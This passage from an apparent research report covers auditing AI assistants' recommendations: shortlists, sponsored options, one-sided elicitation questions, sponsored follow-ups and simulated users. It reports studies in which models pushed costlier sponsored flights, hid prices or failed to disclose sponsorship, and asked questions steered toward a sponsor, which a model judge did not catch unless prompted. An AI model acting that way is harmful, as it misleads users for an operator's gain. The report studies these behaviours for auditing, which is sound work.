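The four added products were all popular, so the product from the replies was usually the obscure one. As the last column shows, a rule that ignores the request and picks the least popular option beats GPT-5 in every category. The models may not have used this shortcut, but a high score isn't evidence that a model understood what the user wanted. The comparison also changed both the instruction and the request.

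To fix both problems, the researchers built 94 pairs of about equally popular cars and kept the instruction the same. GPT-5.4 chose the car from the replies in 45.7 per cent of trials with the real request and 15.4 per cent with somebody else's request. With no request, it always replied that it lacked the information to choose. The request clearly matters, but most of the increase came from trials where the model went from declining to choose to choosing. When GPT-5.4 did pick one of the two cars, it picked the one from the replies 57 per cent of the time, which is too close to chance to show that it could identify which car suited the user better. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance.

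A cleaner test of selection used search queries from a shopping dataset in which people had labelled products as exact matches or irrelevant. Each model chose from one exact match and three irrelevant products. Claude Opus picked the exact match in 73.6 per cent of 500 cases and GPT-5 in 70.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. Some of the misses may come from labelling errors or from product titles that the researchers had cut to 120 characters.

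These supplied-list results don't measure how often a model would leave a good product out of an open-ended answer, because the researchers had already put the product on the list. At best, the results set an upper limit on how often the model would recommend it, since a model that misses a suitable product among four options is unlikely to do better when it has to think of the product first.

### Changing one detail at a time

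Even without a reference set, an auditor can test whether a particular detail in a prompt, such as the brand name, the sponsor or the user's occupation, changes the shortlist. The auditor writes two versions of the prompt that differ only in that detail, runs each many times and compares the lists.

In a hypothetical audit, an assistant recommends one of two care homes, Oakfield or Riverside. It recommends Oakfield in 80 of 100 runs when Oakfield is the sponsor, and in 40 of 100 runs when Riverside is. Switching the sponsor from Riverside to Oakfield therefore raises Oakfield's recommendation rate by 40 percentage points. Averaged over both arrangements, the assistant recommends Oakfield 60 per cent of the time, so it also has a mild preference for Oakfield unrelated to sponsorship. An auditor who tested only the first arrangement couldn't tell how much of the 80 per cent came from sponsorship.

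For longer lists, the auditor can count the names two lists share. But lists also vary when the prompt stays the same, so a fair test requires subtracting that variation. Suppose two lists for the same nurse share 4.2 of their five names on average, while a nurse's list and a builder's share 3.6. The user's occupation then accounts for a difference of 0.6 names. Someone who compared only one list for each would probably have found one or two different names and attributed them all to occupation.

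Small changes to a worse option's description can push a better option off the shortlist. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), researchers controlled the difference in quality between options, then edited the descriptions of worse ones to include phrases designed to trigger a bias. Even highly capable models sometimes left out the best option in tasks covering academic work, shopping and recruitment. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) notes that Allouah and colleagues (2025) found shopping agents respond differently to a "sponsored" label than to a label showing the platform's endorsement.

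### Sponsored options

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a company's interests conflict with the user's. A user asks a travel assistant for a flight. The assistant's *system prompt*, the instructions the company gives it before the conversation, suggests prioritising certain airlines because the company earns a commission on their tickets. The sponsored flight costs nearly twice as much as the only alternative. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline can't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

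Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1 per cent of users whose messages suggested a privileged occupation and 48.6 per cent of those who seemed disadvantaged. Richer travellers get nothing for the extra cost, although it arguably hurts them less.

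The suggestion in the system prompt was deliberately mild, so a model could decline it, but the assistants were still doing what the company had asked. These percentages therefore measure how models behave when an operator wants to favour a sponsor, not how they behave without such an instruction.

In other scenarios, users asked to buy from a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative instead of simply making the purchase. GPT-5.1 did so in 88 or 94 per cent of trials (the paper gives both figures). An auditor who measured only the number of options users consider would count this as an improvement, because the user now has two options instead of one.

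Models can also keep an option on the list while hiding what the user needs to compare it. Qwen 3 Next concealed prices that would have made the sponsored flight look bad in 24 or 29 per cent of trials (the paper gives both figures). GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89 per cent of trials. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsor least often in the main test but was among the worst at disclosure, failing in 98 per cent of trials. Counting brand names would miss both problems, so auditors need to record whether the price, the sponsor and any serious flaw appear next to each option.

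Users may be able to undo some of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on twelve models and reports that a user can defeat the sponsored recommendation with a short prompt asking for a table. This presumably works because a table puts the two prices side by side. But a table can't include a flight that the assistant was never given. Only two of the 23 original models were still available to Maier and colleagues a month after the first study appeared, so results about named models go out of date quickly.

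The role that a company gives an assistant may affect its recommendations as much as sponsorship does. Wadi and Ma (2026), as Li reports, varied whom a shopping agent acted for. They conclude, in the words of their title, that "role assignment induces sponsorship bias". A test of this kind keeps the products, sponsor and request the same and changes only the instruction about whom the model works for. If the role changes the recommendation, an auditor who tests a model without a role can't assume that a retailer's assistant built on the same model will behave the same way.

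Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI has started to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Companies such as Expedia, Booking.com and Amazon run chatbots that recommend products on their own platforms. What an auditor should test depends on where the sponsor enters the system. If the company tells the model who the sponsors are, as in the travel experiment, the whole answer may change, and only a paired comparison will show how. If the company adds a labelled advertisement after the model has finished, the generated set stays the same and the user sees one more option. A sponsor could also influence which questions the assistant asks, and the final ranking might look fair despite that influence.

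Advertising law already covers some of these cases. According to Wu and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective without disclosing that it depends on payment. An assistant that moves a sponsor up its list of "best" flights without saying so seems to fit that description.

Evidence on whether people buy the sponsored product comes from experiments with shoppers. In one, an assistant's persuasion led people to choose sponsored eBooks more often.

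### When the assistant makes the choice

Some assistants search, compare and buy on the user's behalf without returning a list, so the assistant forms the consideration set and the user sees only the result.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In one version, 100 customers each have an assistant, and 300 Mexican restaurants each have an agent. A customer might want flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant searches for restaurants, messages some of them to ask about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one.

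The researchers scored each purchase as the meal's value to the customer minus its price. They set the value at twice the average price of the dishes she wants, or at zero if the restaurant misses any of her requirements. If those dishes cost $20 on average, a restaurant that meets every requirement and charges $18 gives her a benefit of $40 − $18 = $22. A restaurant that charges $15 but lacks the live music she requires gives her a loss of $15. An assistant that chooses a cheap restaurant before checking every requirement therefore risks a much lower score.

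Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the restaurants, however many they could see. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every restaurant.

More results also led to worse purchases. Going from 3 results to 100 lowered the customers' total benefit by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini's thoroughness didn't reliably improve its purchases either. One likely reason is that all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. An assistant that writes to many unsuitable restaurants is more likely to get its first proposal from one of them. When the researchers gave each assistant only the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini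 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

The restaurants and customers were synthetic, and the models are now at least a year old, so the percentages probably don't describe current assistants. The bias towards early offers may also depend on the design of the market. A company could have the assistant wait for all the proposals and then shuffle them. Even so, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) adapted a task from research on human decision-making and also found that models' choices depend on how the environment presents the options.

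An auditor can see what the assistant considered more easily here than in a conversation, because its log records which restaurants it found, contacted and paid. But the customer is worse off than the daughter, who could look at her list of care homes and ask what was missing. The customer receives a meal and an $18 bill, and unless she opens the log she won't know that the assistant wrote to only three of a hundred restaurants.

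## Auditing the questions an assistant asks and suggests

An assistant can rank products fairly and still recommend the wrong one because of what it asked beforehand. If it asks a customer which of two features matters more, her answer shows how she ranks those two, but not how much she cares about anything else. The daughter's answers were similarly limited because every question was about the move. Li calls this *selective elicitation* and gives a small example in which it leads to bad advice, with no sign of the problem in the conversation.

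### Two users who give the same answer

Li's assistant has two pairs of headphones to recommend, both within the customer's budget. Each pair has scores out of 10 for comfort, battery life and a third feature, which this report calls sound quality.

| | Sound quality | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

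Two customers, Ana and Beth, weight these features differently, and each customer's weights add up to 1. A pair's value to a customer is the weighted average of its scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, minus 1/400 for each unit of price above the cheaper pair. For Ana, A is worth 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760.

| | Ana | Beth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on sound quality | 0.68 | 0.22 |
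| Weight on comfort | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Weight on battery life | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Value of A | **0.760** | 0.530 |
| Value of B | 0.525 | **0.801** |

The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both women truthfully answer comfort, and both get B. B is the right pair for Beth, but it is worth only 0.525 to Ana, who could have had a pair worth 0.760. Their transcripts are identical, so nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether the advice was good.

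Recommending B is sensible on the evidence available. Suppose the recommender starts by treating every mix of priorities as equally likely, so that each feature has an expected weight of one third. The two pairs then score almost the same, 0.633 for A and 0.639 for B. When the customer says that comfort matters more than battery life, the expected weight on comfort rises to a half and the weight on battery life falls to a sixth. The weight on sound quality stays at a third because she has said nothing about it. A now scores 0.600 and B scores 0.706.

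The same recommender would respond to other questions as follows:

| Question | Ana's answer and recommendation | Beth's answer and recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort or battery life? | Comfort, so B | Comfort, so B |
| Sound quality or battery life? | Sound quality, so A | Sound quality, so A |
| Sound quality or comfort? | Sound quality, so A | Comfort, so B |

A company that wanted to sell B would have its assistant ask about comfort and battery life, while one that wanted to sell A would have it ask about sound quality and battery life. Both would include battery life because the headphones score the same on it, so it takes up half the question without helping the rival. Only a question that asks customers to choose between sound quality and comfort gets both customers the right pair.

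### When a sponsor influences the question

Li then tested whether a language model would ask such questions on a sponsor's behalf. GPT-6 Sol wrote one question per case under three instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off between the products. The mild commercial instruction added that the platform benefits if the customer picks the sponsored product, but that the model should remain helpful. The targeted instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's strongest feature and the feature on which the products tie, and to leave out the rival's strongest feature.

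A simple program played the customer and answered honestly from fixed, hidden priorities. The model then recommended a product in a fresh session, with no information about which one was sponsored. After a pilot with headphones and backpacks, Li ran 40 held-out cases with chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. The cases covered 20 combinations of a product pair and a customer, each run twice, once with each product sponsored.

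| Instruction | Sponsored product chosen | Average change in value to the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 40% | – |
| Mild commercial | 40% | 0 |
| Targeted | 70% | −0.055 |

The sponsored product was the best option in 16 of the 40 cases, so an impartial adviser would also have chosen it 40 per cent of the time. The targeted questions left 28 customers' outcomes unchanged, made 12 worse and improved none. Those 12 customers lost an average of 0.18, on a scale where buying nothing is worth 0.24. The design implies that the budget ruled out both products in eight cases. If so, the rival product was better in the remaining 16, and the targeted questions shifted three quarters of those choices to the sponsored product.

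A second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, made the same choice in all 120 cases when Li gave it the same questions and answers. A fixed statistical rule was affected almost equally. So a better recommender wouldn't have helped much, because the missing information would not have reached it either.

Li also had a model judge rate 20 of the targeted conversations. It rated the recommendation as consistent with the customer's answer in all 20, even though the customer had lost more than 0.05 in five of them. But it marked all 20 as failing when it rated whether the question covered the main trade-off. A judge can therefore detect one-sided questioning if the auditor tells it to check for that, at least when there are only three features to check.

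The experiment shows that this kind of influence is possible, but gives no evidence that it is common. The only harmful instruction was an explicit order to hide the rival's strength. Under the mild instruction, the model still asked about both distinguishing features in 39 of 40 cases. Li worked alone, relied heavily on AI tools for the code and the draft, and invented the customers' priorities. All the product categories follow the same template, so the 40 cases provide much less evidence than 40 independent products would. Real products also have dozens of features, so an assistant that asks about three will leave out most of them even without a commercial incentive.

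### What assistants ask in practice

Assistants ask questions for many reasons, and most have little to do with widening the user's view. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) classified the questions in four public collections of conversations, including one in which people had written the assistant's side. Between 17 and 28 per cent were "curiosity-oriented", meaning that they invited the user to examine an assumption, explain something or consider an alternative. Many of the others asked for details needed for the task or offered to continue. Questions that asked users to reflect on their own assumptions or take another person's perspective were rarer than other curiosity-oriented ones.

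Their scheme includes a category for leading questions, such as "Isn't this clearly best?" An auditor who counted only leading questions would miss Li's headphone question, which looks like an ordinary request for a preference. The auditor can see what is wrong with it only by comparing it with the questions the assistant could have asked instead.

In the three collections with AI assistants, users were about 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to express curiosity in their reply after a curiosity-oriented question. Borah and colleagues compared each such question with a similar one from the same family of models on the same broad topic. Still, people who were already exploring a subject may have prompted the assistant to ask more exploratory questions. A separate analysis followed conversations for five more turns and found that users who had been asked a curiosity-oriented question showed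 less curiosity for the first three turns, so even the correlation is uncertain.

The researchers also showed 50 people three alternative replies to the same message: a direct answer, a routine question and a curiosity-oriented question. Most preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but they more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would keep them thinking about the topic. A company that trains its assistant on users' preferences could therefore remove the questions most likely to bring up a new option.

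People may like questions more when the subject is their own health. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss one of their own health concerns with two assistants, in random order. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was the Wayfinding AI, a version of it that the researchers had trained and instructed to seek details about the user's situation. The Wayfinding AI's first reply contained clarifying questions in 87.7 per cent of conversations, compared with 8.0 per cent for Gemini.

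With the Wayfinding AI, participants spent more of their messages answering questions and were less likely to change topics. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns instead of 3.3. Participants rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference for which assistant to use next time.

The effect on agenda-setting depends on which topics users would have switched to. One person using the ordinary model first asked about a vaccine and then asked whether type 2 diabetes can be reversed. A series of questions about the vaccine might have helped that person get a better answer, or kept them from raising the subject they cared about more. Sayres and colleagues did not measure which causes or treatments people considered, so the study doesn't show whether they considered more or fewer.

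The screen layout may explain part of the result. In an earlier round with 11 participants, the assistant put its questions within or after long answers, and hardly anyone replied to them. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". For the main study, the researchers put the answer in a separate column so the questions stood out. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the questions. An auditor who counts questions in a transcript should therefore also check whether users answered them.

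### Suggested follow-ups and systems that start the conversation

Many assistants also suggest what the user could ask next. A suggestion puts a topic in front of users before they have shown any interest in it, and they can take it up with one click. Companies have long recognised that this can direct attention to their own products. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes follow-up questions for an Adobe marketing platform, designed partly to introduce users to unfamiliar features. Ten annotators compared these questions with simpler suggestions. They preferred the new questions for revealing features in 33 per cent of comparisons and the simpler ones in 23 per cent. The comparison did not measure whether customers clicked on the suggestions.

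Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested a system that starts the conversation. It analyses a user's social media feed and might report that 75 per cent of it is food and fashion, then offer three or four options, such as more travel posts or a surprise. It asks at most one further question before mixing new posts into the feed. Fourteen people used this system, and another 14 used a chat panel with the same model that responded only after they typed.

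| | System starts | User starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Categories of post browsed, out of 14 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Characters typed (median) | 0 | 73 |
| Perceived control, from 1 to 7 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

Half of the people with the chat panel did not open it in the first five minutes, and some said later that they hadn't known what to write. Clickable options help people who, like the daughter, can't request an alternative because they can't name it.

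The larger number of categories results partly from the design, because the system replaced 20 to 30 per cent of the posts at each refresh once a user had picked an option. It mostly reflects what participants were shown, although they also spent longer on each new post than on each old one. The study was a single laboratory session with 320 posts, and the researchers had filled about 80 per cent of each starting feed with posts from two or three categories.

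A sample of 28 people is too small to rule out a loss of control, although Xie and Qi regard the similar scores for control as an important result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about half a point lower to one point higher with the system that starts. People can also feel in control while choosing from a list that someone else wrote. In the first round, 13 of the 14 participants only clicked on options, so the system determined which directions they could take. If it gave everybody the same options, each person might see more categories while the group became more alike.

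A system can instead encourage people to look further without suggesting where to look. In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) placed short reminders beside a search assistant to check sources, ask follow-up questions or consider overlooked perspectives. They randomly assigned 146 people to search with or without the reminders while researching whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to allow music during exams.

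To measure how widely each person's questions ranged, they calculated *query divergence*:

D = (1/n) × Σ [1 − cos(vᵢ, c)]

Here vᵢ is the embedding of a person's i-th query, n is the number of queries and c is the average of all n embeddings. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Someone who repeats one query scores 0, and someone who makes two unrelated queries scores 0.29.

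| | Without reminders | With reminders | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music in exams | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.045 |
| Social media ban | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The reminders may have worked better for music because, as Singh and colleagues suggest, participants knew less about it and had weaker opinions. But the result for music is weak, since it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing two topics. The measure also tends to rise with the number of queries, even when the queries are no more different from one another. Three unrelated queries score 0.42 and four score 0.50. In the music group, people with reminders made 9.3 queries on average and people without made 6.0. If the average similarity between queries had stayed the same, the extra queries alone would have raised divergence from 0.28 to about 0.30, roughly a third of the reported difference.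 Comparing the average distance between pairs of queries would avoid this problem.

People who saw the reminders were also more confident in their conclusions, with no detectable difference between the topics. Singh and colleagues have not yet reported whether those people learned more, so it isn't clear that their added confidence was justified.

### Selling the next question

Suggested questions can also be sold as advertising. Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) analyse how a platform could let advertisers bid for them in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*. They write that Perplexity, an AI search company, has experimented with sponsored follow-up questions. Most popular search engines, by contrast, have policies against choosing suggested searches for commercial reasons, though there are exceptions.

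In the main example, a user asks about running shoes. She is equally likely to run on trails or roads, and equally likely to be a beginner or experienced. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. Its chance of a sale is 90 per cent with an experienced trail runner, 30 per cent with a beginner trail runner and zero with a road runner. The other sells road shoes and values a sale at $30. Its chance of a sale is 80 per cent with a beginner road runner, 40 per cent with an experienced road runner and zero with a trail runner.

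Before it shows an advertisement, the platform can display one suggestion for the user to click, either "I am looking for trail running shoes" or "I am an experienced trail runner". If it displays the one about trail shoes, half of users click it. If the user clicks, the advertisement is worth $50 × 0.6 = $30 to the trail-shoe company. If not, it is worth $30 × 0.6 = $18 to the road-shoe company. The average is $24.

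| Suggestion | Average value of the advertisement to the winner | Average payment if the winner pays what it is worth to the loser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $15.00 | $9.00 |
| "I am looking for trail running shoes" | $24.00 | $0 |
| "I am an experienced trail runner" | $20.25 | $3.75 |

Bhawalkar and colleagues recommend a single auction for both the suggestion and the advertisement. It would pick the suggestion about trail shoes because that creates the most value for advertisers. They prove that there is no limit to how much worse the results of separate auctions can be.

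They assume that the platform wants to maximise this total value. The last column shows why it might not if it sold the advertisement to the highest bidder at the price the runner-up would pay. Once the platform knows whether the user runs on trails, only one of the two companies wants to reach her, so the price falls to zero. The platform would earn most by asking nothing. Minimum prices or more advertisers would change these figures, but the question that helps the user most won't necessarily be the one that earns the platform most.

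The user's interests affect this model only through her likelihood of buying. A question such as "Would your old shoes do for another year?" might save her the most money, but no advertiser would pay for it. In the care-home case, an agency that sends carers might sponsor a question about help at home, but nobody profits much from asking whether the mother's tablets make her dizzy. Bhawalkar and colleagues write that letting advertisers steer conversations would require the "utmost care". They describe their work as theory and make no claims about their employers' plans. All three work at Google Research, and one also holds a university position.

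### An audit of unasked questions

To find questions that an assistant should have asked, an auditor can list the facts that would change the advice and record which of them come out in conversation. The list is a reference set of facts about the user, and the auditor can build it from the same sources as a list of options. The audit could then proceed in four steps:

1. Write a full description of each test case, including the user's priorities and circumstances.
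2. Change one fact at a time and have experts say whether the best advice changes. Keep the facts that matter.
3. Start a conversation with only what a real user would write at first, and reveal each remaining fact only if the assistant asks for it.
4. Compare the final advice with what the same assistant recommends when it has the full description from the start.

The auditor could also use the assistant to decide which facts matter, by checking whether its advice changes in step 2. This takes less work, but it would miss any fact that the assistant wrongly ignores. If the assistant never considers the effects of medicines, telling it about the tablets won't change its advice, and the auditor would conclude that the assistant didn't need to ask about them.

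Invented results from 100 conversations might look like this:

| Fact | User volunteered it | Assistant asked and user answered | Never came out | Obtained when not volunteered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | 10 | 85 | 5 | 94% |
| Preferred town | 30 | 65 | 5 | 93% |
| Whether the mother wants to stay at home | 10 | 5 | 85 | 6% |
| How she manages at home now | 15 | 10 | 75 | 12% |
| Whether her tablets make her dizzy | 2 | 3 | 95 | 3% |

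Each of this assistant's questions is reasonable, but the ones it asks most often assume that the mother will move, and it rarely obtains the facts that could make a move unnecessary. An auditor who only counted questions would still give it a good score because it asks many.

An assistant also shouldn't ask about everything, because each question takes up the user's time. To decide whether the assistant has asked enough, Li calculates how bad a recommendation could be for any user who might have given the same answers. If a customer says that comfort matters more than battery life, she could still care only about sound quality, and B would then be 0.53 worse for her than A. If she instead says that comfort matters more than sound quality, the worst case for B is that she cares only about battery life, and she would then lose 0.03, the difference in price.

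Li accepts a recommendation if this worst-case loss is at most 0.05. Of the 40 recommendations made after neutral questions, 34 passed this test, but only 16 of those made after targeted questions did. When a recommendation failed after a targeted question, Li's system also asked a neutral question, and the results were then as good as if it had started with the neutral one. The test is therefore more useful for exposing bad questions than for improving on good ones. It also requires a formula for what each option is worth to each possible user, which nobody has for care homes.

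To test whether a sponsor influences an assistant's questions, an auditor can switch the sponsor, as in an audit of shortlists, and compare how often the assistant asks about each feature. The auditor needs many conversations because a single transcript can't show this influence. Outsiders usually can't change a real platform's sponsor, so they would need the company's cooperation or a change of sponsor that happened for other reasons.

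### Simulated users as substitutes for people

Running hundreds of conversations with volunteers is expensive, so auditors are likely to use a simulated user, typically a language model that plays the user from a written description. When an audit looks for questions the assistant failed to ask, the results depend on how readily the simulated user offers information unprompted. Two studies have found that simulated users differ from people in this and other ways.

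*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 31 simulated users and 451 people dealt with the same AI agent on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The simulated users tended to give all their information at the start, cooperated too readily and rarely expressed real uncertainty. The best simulated user scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human users, compared with 92.7 when different groups of people were scored against one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models trained specifically to imitate people or users all scored below 68.

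If simulated users volunteer a fact at the start more often than real users do, an audit can underestimate how often the assistant fails to obtain it. Suppose 20 per cent of real users mention at the start that their mother wants to stay at home, and the assistant obtains this fact from a quarter of the others. The fact then comes out in 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 40 per cent of conversations. If 60 per cent of simulated users mention it at the start, it comes out in 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 per cent. The auditor would report that the fact is missing from 30 per cent of conversations, when it is missing from 60 per cent of real ones. The last column of the audit table corrects for this by counting only users who don't volunteer the fact, and the assistant obtains it from a quarter of them in both cases.

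Simulated users may also take more initiative than real ones. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8 per cent of their turns, and people did so in 9.8 per cent. A simulated daughter who asks "Is there anything else I should consider?" invites the assistant to mention home care, and many real users wouldn't ask. The assistant asked questions in 51.8 per cent of its turns with simulated users and 56.3 per cent of its turns with people.

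Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. The same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for American speakers of standard English. Averaged over levels of difficulty, the gap between success rates with simulated and real users was 20.3 percentage points for the first group and 11.7 points for the second. An audit that relied on these simulations could miss that an assistant's questions work badly for a particular group.

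Conversations with people and with simulated users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind and held the user mainly responsible for 62 per cent of those with people and 40 per cent of those with simulated users. People misunderstood the agent or followed only part of their instructions more often than simulated users did. Simulated users would presumably also be less likely than Sayres and colleagues' participants to overlook a question at the end of a long answer.

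Both studies used the same set of customer-service tasks, in which even the human participants played a role, with a definite goal and a written brief. Someone looking for care for a parent may not know what she wants or which facts are relevant, so simulated users could be even less realistic in such conversations.

Simulated users are still useful for comparing two versions of an assistant if the auditor controls what they reveal. Li did this by having a simple program answer only the question the assistant had asked. An auditor could also begin each conversation with a message that a real person wrote, repeat the audit with several models simulating the user, and run a few dozen of the cases with volunteers. If the volunteers reveal the listed facts about as often as the simulated users do, the larger simulation is more credible. If they don't, the auditor can adjust how much the simulated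 users reveal.

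## Experiments on what users write, ask and choose

Only an experiment with people can show whether an assistant changes what they consider, because a simulated user has nothing in mind before a conversation and no decision to make after it. In the randomised trial of 2,000 people choosing care for a parent, for example, half might discuss the problem with an assistant for twenty minutes while the other half think about it alone and make notes. Everyone then answers the same question: "What are you thinking of doing? List everything you have in mind."

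The question should be open-ended. A checklist that includes home care would remind everybody of it, including people who had stopped thinking of it during the conversation, so the two groups would look more alike than they are. However, people answering an open-ended question leave out options that seem too obvious to write down. Researchers can catch these by showing a checklist on the next screen, when people can no longer go back and change their answers.

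Coders, who may be people or model judges, then have to decide whether a phrase like "get a lady in to do Mum's breakfast" counts as home care. They shouldn't know which group wrote each list. Removing the group labels may not hide this completely, since people pick up an assistant's vocabulary. A judge may also recognise "domiciliary care agency" more reliably than the everyday phrase, so researchers should check the judge's recall in each group, just as auditors should check it for each model.

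If participants list the options they are considering straight after the conversation, the list partly reflects what they just read on the screen. Asking again two weeks later shows which options stayed in mind while their families were deciding. Some participants will have dropped out by then, and if those who used the assistant drop out for different reasons from the others, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

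Researchers can also measure a chatbot's influence in a later conversation with another person. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss a social issue first with a chatbot that opposed their views, reinforced them or stayed balanced, and then with a human partner. People whose chatbot had opposed them changed their opinions more, and people whose chatbot had agreed with them used more agreeable language with their partner. The study measured opinions and style, but researchers could use the same design to count the topics people bring up. They would need more participants, since three groups of about 28 can reveal only large differences.

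### Asking beforehand can change the answer

Asking people at the start what they have in mind helps researchers distinguish what the assistant added from what it displaced, but it can also change what people consider later. Someone who has just written down "home care" is more likely to remember it, raise it with the assistant and list it again at the end.

A separate pre-test group avoids this. The researchers pick 500 extra people at random and ask them what they have in mind, but don't include them in the trial. Their answers estimate what everyone else had in mind at the start, and nobody in the trial has seen the question. However, this method gives only averages. If 30 per cent of the pre-test group list home care and 23 per cent of the assisted group do so later, the researchers can't tell who dropped it.

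To link the two lists for the same person, researchers can ask a random half of each group beforehand. Psychologists call this a Solomon four-group design, after Richard Solomon, who proposed it in 1949. Invented results for the share of people who list home care at the end might look like this:

| | Asked beforehand | Not asked beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 38% | 30% |
| Assistant | 36% | 23% |
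| Difference | −2 points | −7 points |

The assistant lowers home care's share by 7 points among people who did not answer the early question, but by only 2 points among people who did, because writing the option down made them less likely to drop it. Researchers who asked everyone the early question would have concluded that the assistant has little effect. Detecting this problem takes a large sample. Even with 500 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the gap between the two effects is about 8 points, so the researchers could easily miss a gap of 5. They should take their main result from the people they did not ask, and use the others only to study who gained or lost an option.

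### What people write about with an assistant

Researchers cannot observe consideration sets directly, but they can see which topics a person writes about. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment in which people wrote a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. After exclusions, 462 people wrote alone as a control group, 423 had a writing assistant set up to favour social media, and 406 had one set up to criticise it. In both assisted groups, the assistant displayed a suggested continuation at the cursor whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

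Bhat and colleagues analyzed logs from an earlier experiment to find out which topics the assistant's suggestions had introduced. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran that experiment with an assistant based on GPT-3 and published it in 2023. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports its main result, that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it.

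The researchers used language models to propose topics from a sample of the text, merged these by hand into 20, and had GPT-4o label every passage. The topics included addiction and distraction, global connectivity, mental health, privacy and loneliness. They read samples to judge whether the labels were plausible, but don't report recall or precision.

People with the positive assistant wrote more than the control group about global connectivity and about friends and family, while people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Because the original experiment assigned people to groups at random, these differences are good evidence that the assistants changed what people wrote about. Comparing the two assistants best isolates the effect of slant, since both groups saw suggestions as they wrote and only the slant differed.

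The comparison with the control group is a little weaker. GPT-4o labelled whole sentences in the control essays but the bursts of text between pauses in the other two groups, so some of the difference could come from the labelling. Bhat and colleagues also discarded 215 of the 1,506 original sessions, some because people took an unusually long or short time. The assistants affected how long people took, so discarding those sessions could have made the remaining groups less alike.

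The control group's sentences cover a broader area than those of either assisted group on a map that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Maps of this kind distort distances, so the difference only suggests that each assisted group, taken as a whole, covered a narrower range of topics. The map also pools everyone's sentences, so it can't show whether individual writers covered fewer topics.

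### Why the correlations are weaker evidence

Bhat and colleagues also compared the topics of the suggestions with the topics of the essays. The topic of addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions. Its frequency was 14.5 per cent in the finished essays and 7.5 per cent in the text that people had typed themselves. Across 20 topics and two assistants (40 data points), a topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in its share of the essays and 51 per cent of the variation in its share of the self-written text.

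Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when counting only text the writers typed themselves. If 10 per cent of people would write about a topic without a suggestion, these ratios mean that about 31 per cent would write about it after seeing one, or about 15 per cent counting only text they typed themselves. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words about it, about two of which the writer had typed.

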